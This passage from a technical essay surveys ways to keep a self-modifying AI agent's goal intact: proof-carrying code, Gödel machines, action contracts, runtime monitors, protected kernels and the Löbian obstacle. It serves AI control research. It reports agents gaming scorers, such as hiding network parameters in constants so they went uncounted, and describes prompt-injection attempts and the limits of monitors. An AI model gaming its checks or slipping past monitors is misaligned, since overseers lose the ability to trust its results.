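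Even with perfect labels, the checks certify only which data can reach which action. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' untrusted subject lines. Without requesting them, the model classified a large payment as suspicious based on its amount and changed the password. The policy allowed this because only trusted data had influenced the decision. It would also have allowed the change if the model had misjudged the payment or had changed the password to serve some other goal.

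## Updates that carry their own proofs

The gates described so far do most of the reasoning themselves. The agent can help by rewording a refused update or supplying a loop invariant, but the gate will still refuse a harmless update if its method is too coarse to show that it is harmless. With proof-carrying code, the sender does the reasoning and attaches a proof that the code is acceptable. The receiver only has to check the proof.

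Necula and Lee developed the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for programs that users want to run inside an operating system's kernel, where a faulty program can damage the rest of the system. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) set out more of the theory and applied it to programs with loops.

### From a policy to a proof

The procedure has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a policy. It consists of a precondition, which the receiver guarantees when the program starts, a postcondition, which must hold if the program finishes, any checks that must succeed along the way, and the logical rules that proofs may use.
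2. The sender computes a statement from the code, called the verification condition, and proves it.
3. The sender delivers the code and the proof together.
4. The receiver computes the verification condition again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.
5. If the proof passes, the receiver can run the code any number of times without further checks.

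To compute the verification condition, both parties work backwards from the end of the program:

```
at the end:                   the postcondition
before  x = e:                the condition after it, with e in place of x
before  if t: c1 else: c2:    if t is true, the condition before c1;
                              if t is false, the condition before c2
```

Necula and Lee's safety theorem applies to every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition. If the verification condition has a proof, such a run never fails a check, and the postcondition holds if the run finishes. A program that runs forever can meet these guarantees, so a receiver that needs an answer must separately require that the program halt.

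Tampering doesn't help an attacker. Changing the code usually changes the verification condition, and then the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof still holds, the altered code also satisfies the policy.

### What the proofs look like for A, B and C

For the delivery agent, the agent is the sender and the gate is the receiver. To protect the stored goal, the policy can use `w = 10` as both precondition and postcondition. Working backwards through update A gives:

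```
at the end               w = 10
before  w = w - d        w - d = 10
before  w = w + d        (w + d) - d = 10
```

The verification condition is that, for every `w` and `d`, if `w` is 10 then `(w + d) - d` is 10. To prove it, a rule of arithmetic gives `(w + d) - d = w` for every `d`, and the precondition gives `w = 10`. The gate therefore accepts A, avoiding the false alarm from the interval analysis. Because the verification condition keeps `d` as a symbol, the proof doesn't need `d` to lie between 0 and 5.

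Necula and Lee's first example uses the same rule, because their program adds 8 to a memory address and later subtracts it. They had to state the rule for 64-bit arithmetic, in which a sum that grows too large wraps around to a small number. The rule still holds if the original number fits in 64 bits. It would be false for floating-point numbers, since adding a huge `d` to `w` and then subtracting it can lose `w` to rounding. A false rule in the policy could produce false certificates, so whoever writes the policy has to match its rules to the machine.

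Update B needs only a proof that 10 equals 10 in each branch. Update L contains a loop, so the agent has to supply the loop's invariant along with the proof.

Update C also passes under this policy. It never assigns to `w`, so its verification condition is "if `w` is 10, then `w` is 10". To make the gate refuse C, the owners must add a condition on the plan that the agent carries out:

```
for every plan p in the list:
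    chosen.fuel_cost + 10 * chosen.minutes_late
        <= p.fuel_cost + 10 * p.minutes_late
```

Under C, `chosen` is always the first plan, so the agent would have to prove that the first plan in any list is at least as good as all the others. That claim is false when the plan with a score of 80 comes before the one with a score of 50. If the policy's rules are sound, no proof exists, so the gate rejects C.

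The original planner does have a proof. The planner examines the plans one by one, and the proof's invariant is that the best plan so far is no worse than any plan already examined. The proof works for any number of plans because its logic can express "for every plan", which octagons cannot.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

A proof is a series of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A checker only has to confirm that each step applies its rule correctly. Whoever searches for a proof has to choose among many possible steps, may have to invent an invariant, and has no general way to tell whether a proof exists.

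Necula and Lee measured the difference with four packet filters they wrote in assembly language. A packet filter is a small program that decides which network packets the kernel passes to an application.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
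| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof without help took about 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. When the search got stuck, a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. The checker was about five pages of C code. A filter accepted by the kernel ran about ten times as fast as the usual interpreted kind, which checks every memory access. The TCP filter made up for the time spent on its proof after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of the recorded network traffic.

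Loops were harder because Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to automation, though checking a 39-instruction checksum routine took only 3.6 milliseconds. Proofs can also grow exponentially with program length when a program has many branches in a row. Their filters avoided this, with proofs about three times the size of the code. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, which describes a later system, reports proofs 10% to 40% the size of the code. Proofs have since become much easier to find, as a later section describes.

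The sender can also change the program to make the proof easier. If the delivery agent can't prove that a new planner always finds the best plan, it can add a final loop that compares the result with every plan on the list and switches to any better one. The proof then needs to cover only the loop, though the comparison takes extra computation each time the agent plans.

The receiver still has to trust the checker, the rules, and the program that computes the verification condition. A textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a variant that minimizes the receiver's part but requires the sender to supply much more detailed proofs.

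### The Gödel machine

In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, sender and receiver are parts of the same program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that runs two processes. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a rewrite of the agent's software would be useful. A rewrite can replace any of this software, including the proof searcher.

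The searcher starts from the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, and from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state
- the agent's own initial code
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the rewards and costs of events and actions, including the cost of computation
- the utility function, typically the total reward the agent can expect over the rest of its life

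It then runs many small programs, each of which may write a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. Every round doubles the time limits, so a program that never finishes cannot hold up the others for good. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule, which keeps invalid steps out. The agent carries out a rewrite when a proof ends in a statement of this form:

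```
expected utility if the agent switches to the rewrite at time t
    >  expected utility if it carries on as it is
```

The time `t` is included because an agent's situation changes while it searches for a proof. The agent does not use a proof that it finishes after `t`.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that the agent will not miss a better rewrite by taking the first small improvement it can prove. If the agent does not switch, it keeps searching and will install any better rewrite whose usefulness it proves later. The second line of the inequality therefore includes the value of waiting, so a proof of the inequality shows that switching now is better than waiting.

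For this theorem, Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent. They also have to be true, since consistent axioms could misdescribe the environment and justify a harmful rewrite. "Optimal" here is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial search method. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever find a rewrite.

The inequality uses the agent's current utility function on both sides, so the agent would replace its goal only after proving that the replacement served the current goal better. Omohundro argued that an agent would want to protect its goal, and the Gödel machine turns that motive into a test that every rewrite must pass. The test protects behaviour rather than the stored goal, because a rewrite may change the contents of memory if the consequences are good.

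It also requires more than goal integrity. Suppose the delivery agent were a Gödel machine whose utility was higher when its plans had lower scores. It would reject update C, which chooses worse plans, but also A, which improves nothing. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version that allows rewrites at least as good as continuing without them. A could pass that version only if its two extra instructions did not lower the agent's utility.

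The inequality is sometimes easy to prove. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, and the agent can show that this is worth the brief interruption without calculating either expected utility. But he acknowledges that in some environments no such proof exists for any rewrite. He also acknowledges that a real agent must pass over improvements it can't prove worthwhile with the time and memory it has. Rewriting the proof searcher raises a further difficulty because of Löb's theorem, which a later section explains.

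For agents built on language models, the axioms are probably the greater problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may confuse the model if its makers optimised it for a different setup, even though it seems bound to help. Whether it helps depends on the model's training and on the tasks, and nobody has axioms that settle this.

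Goal integrity is often a much narrower claim than improvement. The proof for A involves two variables and needs no model of roads or traffic. Even the proof that a planner always picks the lowest-scoring plan concerns only the list of plans. So even if it is hard to prove that a rewrite is useful, that is weak evidence that proving goal integrity is equally hard.

### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code but drops the proofs. It starts with one coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, lets the agent edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tested tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several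 programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose this rule because a poor version can lead to a good one, and the ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops in score. So the system doesn't guarantee that a change it keeps improves the score, let alone the agent.

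A proof of Schmidhuber's inequality covers everything the agent might encounter, as far as the axioms describe it, but a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations. They ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

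Later systems changed how the search chooses among agents. Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites their theorem that, under certain assumptions, access to the true value of this score would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. But the system has to estimate that value from tests, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the system as an approximation to the ideal.

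In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents write mathematical proofs in Lean and can rewrite their own prompts, tools and methods. A fixed program outside the agents' reach counts a problem as solved only if Lean accepts the proof, which makes it hard for an agent to fake success. But Lean doesn't check whether a rewrite improves the agent. The initial agent solved 12.7% of a separate set of test problems. An agent from generation 9 solved only 11.9%, while one from generation 15 solved 45.1%.

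Li and colleagues contrast this with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator changes along with the agent. That design suits tasks without a fixed right answer, but it lets the standard of success change, which a gate for goal integrity is supposed to prevent.

An agent could use benchmarks to decide whether a new planner is faster or more inventive, and install it only with a proof that it preserves the agent's goal. A misleading benchmark might then reduce the agent's performance, but it couldn't make the proof checker accept a change of goal.

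### Proofs for actions instead of updates

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for each action an agent takes, but not for its code. The paper addresses cases where people hire an agent they can't inspect, perhaps from a company with its own interests.

Both parties agree on a contract in a formal language. It lists the constraints that must always hold, the tools the agent may use, and a goal the agent must reach to be paid. Each tool has a model that over-approximates what can happen during a call, including failures and changes from outside. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to call a tool.

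For each request, the Airlock derives a statement that the agent must prove, called the obligation:

```
for every state s that satisfies the constraints
and is compatible with what the agent can see:
    the tool's model covers this call from s, and
    every state the model allows during the call
        satisfies the constraints
```

The agent has to consider every compatible state because some information may be hidden from it. The model must cover the call because otherwise it might allow no states at all. Then "every state satisfies the constraints" would be true automatically, and the Airlock would approve a call it had no information about.

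In the paper's example of a travel contract, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a language model that both parties have agreed on. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300 EUR fee.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 EUR. To book another room for up to 1,000 EUR, it would have to prove, among other things, that 900 + 1,000 is at most 2,000. No proof would exist for a room at 1,200 EUR, because the total would be 2,100.

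Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. It also rejects a request for payment while the visa is pending. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent can prove that it has met the goal, and the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main theorems about the contract:

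- Compliance. From the moment the contract starts until it closes, the constraints hold at every instant, including during a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits.
- Completion. The contract ends in at most one of three ways. It never starts because the initial conditions fail, it pays out from a state in which the goal holds, or it terminates by the agreed procedure, for example with a refund at the deadline.

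The compliance proof goes step by step. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraints, and each approved call preserves them. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control routine that also preserves them, for instance by ending the contract before the deadline passes. Preparing a proof takes time, so the obligation must also allow for a stated number of these control steps before the call begins. The theorems assume that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models leave nothing out, that the control routine meets its specification, and that the Airlock runs as designed. Applying the theorems to real money and passports requires further assumptions, including that the Airlock's records match the world.

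None of these assumptions concerns the agent's reasoning or intentions, so the guarantee holds for any agent in the sandbox, including one that rewrites itself between calls. The Airlock doesn't evaluate updates, so it raises no false alarms about them. But it doesn't certify goal integrity, because the guarantee covers only the agent's actions. In the travel example, the agent may prefer hotels that pay a commission as long as they have a rating of 7. A delivery agent whose contract limited only its fuel spending could set `w` to 3, arrive late every day and never break the contract.

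The delivery agent's owners could add a constraint that each plan it carries out must have the lowest score on the list, with the weight fixed at 10. The agent would then need a new proof for every delivery. After update C, it could still make a delivery whenever the first plan had the lowest score, but the Airlock would block all other deliveries.

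## Monitors that check the system while it runs

A monitor watches a program run and intervenes when the next step would break a rule, so it doesn't need a proof or a prediction of what the program will do. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by contrast, approves an action only if the agent supplies a proof. No gate can correctly classify every version of update H, because H changes `w` only if some other program M halts. A monitor can let H run and intervene if H is about to set `w` to 3.

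### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees a single run as it happens and can only stop the program. He showed that it can enforce only safety properties, the rules whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps:

- The monitor sees one run, so the rule must allow or forbid each run without reference to any other.
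- The monitor can't see the future, so it can't excuse a forbidden beginning in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- The monitor has to act at some point, so every forbidden run must have a forbidden beginning of finite length.

"`w` never takes a value other than 10" is a safety property. "Every parcel eventually arrives" isn't, because a parcel that has been waiting for a year could still arrive tomorrow. A monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent, since that wouldn't deliver the parcel. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. Similarly, a monitor can prevent the delivery agent from carrying out bad plans, but it can't make the agent carry out good ones.

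Schneider describes such monitors as security automata, which have a set of states, including one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each allowed step. Before the program takes a step, the monitor looks for a matching transition. If it finds one, the automaton makes the transition and the program proceeds; otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

For the delivery agent, one state is enough:

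```
start ──► [ w is 10 ] ──┐   a step that does not write to w,
               ▲        │   or a write that gives w the value 10
               └────────┘

a write that gives w any other value: no arrow, so the agent stops
```

If the message value `d` is 3, the first line of update A would set `w` to 13, so the monitor stops the agent just before the write. The stored goal is safe, but the agent no longer delivers anything. This false alarm depends on the message. If `d` is 0, both lines write 10 and A runs to the end. Update L adds 1 to `w` five times and then subtracts 5, and the monitor always stops it on the first pass through the loop. Update B runs normally because both of its branches write 10.

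Update C also runs normally because it never writes to `w`. To catch it, a monitor has to rescore every plan on the list with the weight at 10, like the judge in the discussion of Rice's theorem, and stop the agent if another plan scores lower than the chosen one. This monitor lets A and L through because it ignores `w` and checks only the result.

### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can do more than stop a program. Their edit automaton checks each action the program is about to take and can suppress it or insert a different one. The automaton must be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the policy being enforced, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the policy comes out unchanged or equivalent.

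An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions, pretend to the program that they have happened, and release them once it knows that the series obeys the rule. Databases treat transactions in much the same way. For the delivery agent, the monitor could work like this:

```
during an update:    keep writes to w in a buffer
                     if the update reads w, return the buffered value
when it finishes:    if the buffered value is 10, release the writes
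                     otherwise discard them
```

With `d` at 3, the buffer holds 13 after A's first line. The second line reads 13, subtracts 3 and leaves 10, so the monitor releases the writes. It releases L's writes for the same reason. If an update leaves 3 in the buffer, the monitor discards the writes, and the agent continues with `w` at 10.

A monitor that can only stop the agent could also accept A by checking `w` only after the update finished. But if an update had changed the goal, the wrong value would already be in memory when the monitor stopped the agent. Neither version should wait that long if the agent plans during the update, as it does under update H.

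Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a larger class of rules, which they call renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid beginnings. A run may therefore break the rule for a while, as A does between its two lines, as long as it keeps returning to compliance. The monitor must also be able to decide whether any finite run is valid, and a run with no actions must count as valid.

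The method fails when the monitor can't fake an action's effects. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply. The monitor has to decide whether to send the email before it can see what the program does with the reply. Similarly, the delivery agent's monitor can hold back writes to memory, but it can't hold back a van until it knows whether the van arrived.

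*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to language-model agents whose actions, such as payments, can't be undone. Suppose a gate must decide on each action before it happens and must never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Even with perfect information about the past, it can enforce only safety properties. It can't, for example, enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation came. But if the payment has to go out first, allowing it risks a violation, and blocking it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come.

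### Events a monitor can see but not prevent

Some safety properties are also out of reach, because a monitor can't stop everything it observes. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
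- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

Both are safety properties, since a violation of either shows up at a definite moment. A monitor can enforce the first by counting ticks and refusing logins, but it can't enforce the second. Three ticks after a request, the system has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has no violation to act on. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick.

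Basin and colleagues therefore generalise the definition of safety. Under their definition, every forbidden run must have a beginning that no continuation can repair, and that beginning must not end with an event the monitor can only observe. This ensures that the monitor can block an event before the violation becomes final.

If a hardware fault can change the weight `w`, a monitor can't enforce "`w` is always 10", because it can't prevent the fault. It can enforce "the agent never chooses a plan while `w` is not 10" by blocking the planner until someone restores the value. This weaker rule is probably enough for goal integrity, since a wrong weight does no harm until the agent uses it.

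### Why influence takes more than one run to see

A monitor has more trouble with the second strength of goal integrity, that untrusted messages don't influence `w`. Consider two updates:

```
Update E:   read the latest message
            if it contains "urgent":  w = 10
            else:                     w = 12

Update F:   read the latest message
            w = 12
```

The message determines the weight `w` in E but has no influence on it in F, although F does change the stored goal. If the message is "hello", both updates read it and write 12, so a monitor that observes only reads and writes can't distinguish them. To keep the message from determining `w`, the monitor has to stop E before E writes 12, so it also stops F.

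Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such rules. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary rule, or trace property, is a set P of allowed runs. A hyperproperty is a set H of allowed sets of runs:

```
the system satisfies P if    T ⊆ P
the system satisfies H if    T ∈ H
```

Noninterference, which the type systems described earlier guarantee, is a hyperproperty because it compares runs with different messages.

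Stopping runs never breaks a trace property that is a safety property, but it can break some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so either output is possible whatever the secret is. Removing all the runs except those that output the secret bit adds no new runs, but the output then reveals the secret.

Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow instead enforce some stricter rule. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind monitor for coding agents, is a practical example. It runs each of the agent's commands in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. A proxy intercepts outgoing network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent.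 Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether also keeps a label on each file. In one example, it lets an agent upload a public report. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report, which changes the report's label to "sensitive", and Tether refuses the same upload command. System calls don't reveal exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed from the first to the second, even if the script wrote something unrelated. A similar rule that protected `w` from messages would refuse both A and B, because each reads a message before it writes to `w`.

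Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of recorded agent runs. Where it could trace all the actions, it blocked every attack and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. They excluded attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, and attacks that pass through something Tether can't trace in detail, such as a database, although Tether can block all access to it.

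For rules that depend on meaning, such as "don't send personal information to strangers", a monitor usually has to rely on a judge that can make mistakes. Ray placed a small language model in front of an agent's tool calls and ran 949 tasks with and without it. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4. But the judge blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a more permissive judge, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, a reduction that could have been due to chance. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the strict judge was present. Blocking a call changes what an agent tries next, so we can't fully predict how well a monitor will work from recordings of an unmonitored agent.

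### Building the monitor into the program

A monitor doesn't have to run beside a program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), studied tools that rewrite a program before it runs. A rewriting tool R enforces a rule if two things hold for every program M:

```
R(M) obeys the rule
if M obeys the rule, R(M) behaves the same as M
```

Suppose the rule is that `w` must stay at 10. The tool can insert a test before every write to `w` that stops the program if the new value isn't 10. The rewritten program satisfies the rule because the test blocks every other value. If the original program already satisfied the rule, the test never stops it, so the rewritten program does everything the original did.

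Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a program that must not write to a disk's boot sector, the part that starts the computer. Before each step, the rewritten program simulates the original for one step on every possible input symbol, and it stops if any simulation writes to the boot sector.

A gate can apply this wrapping argument by inserting the tests itself and accepting the result, without working out whether the original update obeys the rule. Every update that obeys the rule then has an accepted twin with the same behaviour, even if nobody can prove that the original was harmless. For example, a gate can today accept the wrapped twin of the version of H that changes `w` only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, the twin plans deliveries forever, exactly as H would. If it is false, the twin stops just before it sets `w` to 3. The gate doesn't have to determine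 which of these will happen, so there is no conflict with Rice's theorem.

Adding the line `w = 10` to an update, as in the section on abstract interpretation, gives a similar result for the stored goal. Wrapping is more general because it works for other rules that a monitor can enforce, including one that rescores the chosen plan. It depends on several conditions:

- The monitor must recognise each violation in time to prevent it, and stopping the program must not itself break the rule. A monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce a rule against stopping.
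- "The same behaviour" must allow for the time the tests take. An update that reads a clock may act differently once it runs more slowly.
- The program must not be able to overwrite the tests, and its behaviour must not depend on reading its own text, which the tests change.
- The tests must cover every route to `w`.

Running the tests also takes time. A monitor that had to examine every change in a program's memory would interrupt the program at every instruction, which Schneider thinks could slow it greatly. Hardware can reduce the number of interruptions. For `w`, the owners could set the processor's memory protection to interrupt the program only when it tries to write to the place where `w` is stored. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that checking a rule for a language-model agent takes milliseconds, which is short compared with the time the model takes to choose an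 action.

Static analysis can remove some of the tests before the program runs. Schneider describes prototypes, built with Úlfar Erlingsson, that simplify the inserted code wherever analysis shows part of it is unnecessary. In update B, both writes set `w` to the constant 10, so a tool could delete both tests. If an analysis is too coarse to prove that a write is safe, the tool can leave the test in place, so the imprecision slows the program slightly instead of causing a refusal.

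A greater drawback is that monitors detect problems late. A static gate rejects a bad update before the update runs, but a monitor may stop the agent in the middle of a delivery, possibly years after the update was installed. Hamlen and colleagues point out that someone may then have to undo a partly completed computation.

Rewriting can also enforce some rules that monitors can't. Hamlen and colleagues consider a folder that contains a secret file, with the rule that programs must behave as if the file didn't exist. This rule compares what a program does with what it would have done without the file, and they show that no monitor can enforce it. A rewriting tool can, by removing the file from every folder listing the program receives. This prevents programs from reacting to the file without changing the behavior of those that would have ignored it.

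The same idea works for influence on `w`. A rewriting tool could run the part of an update that calculates `w` on a fixed blank message instead of the real one. This gives the same `w` if the real message never affected it, and removes the message's influence if it did. As long as the calculation finishes on the blank message, E always sets `w` to 12, whatever the real message says, and F isn't stopped. The owners would need another check if they also wanted `w` to stay at 10.

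Rewriting also fails to enforce some rules. One is that a planner must return a plan for at least one list. If a tool R could enforce this rule without changing how obedient planners behave, we could use it to decide whether any given planner M ever answers, which is as hard as the halting problem. We would first build a planner M′ that takes a list and a number i, runs M on the list for i steps, and answers only if M has answered by then. R(M′) must answer for some list and number, and we can find such a pair by trying all of them for longer and longer. We would then run M on that list for that many steps. If M answers, it obeys the rule. If it doesn't, R(M′) behaves differently from M′, so M′ must have broken the rule, which means that M never answers for any list.

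### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Schneider requires that the program can't write to the automaton's states or transitions. An ordinary program might break this condition by accident, but a self-modifying agent changes code as part of its normal work. If the agent can edit the automaton for `w`, it can allow any new weight by adding one transition. If the tests are part of the planner, the next planner may leave them out. The gate must therefore reinsert them in every update, and the agent must not be able to edit the gate.

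*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies this principle to a research agent that can rewrite parts of itself. It divides the system into a "genome", which the agent may edit, and a "kernel", which it can't. The genome contains prompts, tools, advice from earlier runs and the procedure for proposing improvements. The kernel contains everything that would let the agent change its own grade, including the scoring programs, hidden test data and the gate that new versions must pass.

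The kernel accepts an edit to the genome only if it passes these checks:

- The edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte.
- The new version's scores on two sets of tasks don't fall by more than 0.03.
- The new version costs no more than 1.5 times as much to run.

If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review. The file check is syntactic and can be exact, but the score checks are only tests.

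The kernel also monitors an agent's spending. It checks the total before each call to the language model and ends the run once the total reaches a limit, normally $4. The cost of the last call is added after the check, so a run may end slightly over the limit.

In Ganesan's experiments, only one edit that the system wrote itself reached the gate. It added four pieces of advice, such as not repeating searches covered by earlier notes. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost roughly doubled, so the gate rejected the edit. This gives little evidence of how the gate would handle an edit that damaged the agent's goal.

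The scoring programs were protected from edits but still had flaws, which agents exploited four times while working on research problems. One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of its network's five parameters into program constants, so the scorer counted only one. Two of the verifiers, the programs that check solutions, remained exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them.

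In a later run, an agent wrote the scoring program for a task that asked for a sorting network with as few comparisons as possible. It reversed the scoring range, so better networks scored lower. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, and one that matched the record of 180 scored 0.455. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but the kernel would have scored it 0.364 and ranked it below both. The kernel's validation, an adversarial audit and an independent check of the result all missed the mistake.

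## Whether a guarantee survives many rewrites

A gate checks one update at a time, but an agent that keeps improving itself may install thousands, each written by the version before it. Its owners need to know whether a guarantee about a single update extends to the whole series.

### A fixed gate and an invariant

Let I be the property the owners want to preserve. For the delivery agent, I could be that `w` is 10 and that the planner always picks the plan with the lowest original score. Three premises are enough:

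- Start: the first version satisfies I.
- Soundness: if a version satisfies I and the gate accepts an update to it, the new version also satisfies I.
- Control: the agent's code changes only through updates that the gate has accepted, and no version can alter the gate.

Every later version then satisfies I, by induction. The first version satisfies I by assumption. If a version satisfies I, control ensures that its successor came through the gate, and soundness ensures that the successor also satisfies I. The argument holds for any number of versions and doesn't require predicting what later ones will look like.

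Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes much the same arrangement for programming languages that let a program inspect and modify itself. If each modification must come with a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing.

The property has to refer to the original goal, not to the previous version. Suppose a gate accepts any planner whose choices score at most 1% higher than its predecessor's, where lower scores are better. After 100 updates, the agent's plans may score 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as high as the original planner's. Comparing every new planner with the original one would limit the total increase to 1%.

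### Why a gate can't vouch for its successor

A fixed gate will reject the same harmless updates forever, so the agent may have reason to replace it with a better one. But Pu and colleagues warn that changes to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results. Once the agent can replace its gate, someone has to show that each new gate is sound.

Suppose the current gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the update keeps the goal. The proof must use a fixed set of axioms and rules, called the theory T. The agent now proposes a new gate that also relies on proofs in T but checks them faster. Before accepting it, the current gate requires a proof in T that the new gate is sound.

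The agent can't prove this by checking each update the new gate will accept, because it doesn't yet know what those updates will be. It has to reason about them without that knowledge, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call Vingean reflection. *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a cognitive system, especially one much like yourself, whose exact outputs you can't predict. Its example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves people couldn't predict, though they could see from the way it searched through possible games that it was trying to win. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions in this way.

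The proof therefore has to be general:

```
for every update u:
    if T proves "u keeps the goal", then u keeps the goal
```

This looks like a modest claim for T to make about itself, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. It applies to ordinary arithmetic and to stronger theories. For any statement S:

```
if      T proves "if T proves S, then S"
then    T proves S
```

The proof uses three facts about what T can prove, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions:

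- If T proves a statement, then T also proves that the statement is provable.
- T proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Now assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let L be a sentence that refers to itself and says "if T proves L, then S". T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable.
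2. L says that S follows if L is provable. So S is provable too.
3. By assumption, if S is provable, then S is true. So S is true.

T has now proved that if L is provable, then S. That statement is L itself, so T has proved L. T therefore also proves that L is provable, and hence proves S.

Let S be the statement that an update which sets `w` to 3 keeps the goal. T can prove that S is false. If T also proved the general claim about updates, it would prove "if T proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem it would then prove S, which contradicts its proof that S is false. So if T is consistent, it can't prove the general claim, and the current gate has to reject the new gate, even if the new gate is an exact copy of the current one.

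Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that build a successor only after proving that doing so achieves their goal. The Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty when it evaluates a new proof searcher. It has to show that the rewrites the searcher will find are worth making, and it can't rely on the claim that whatever the searcher proves is true.

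The obstacle causes false alarms but not false certificates. An agent that can't justify a new gate keeps the old one, so the induction still holds.

### Ways round the obstacle

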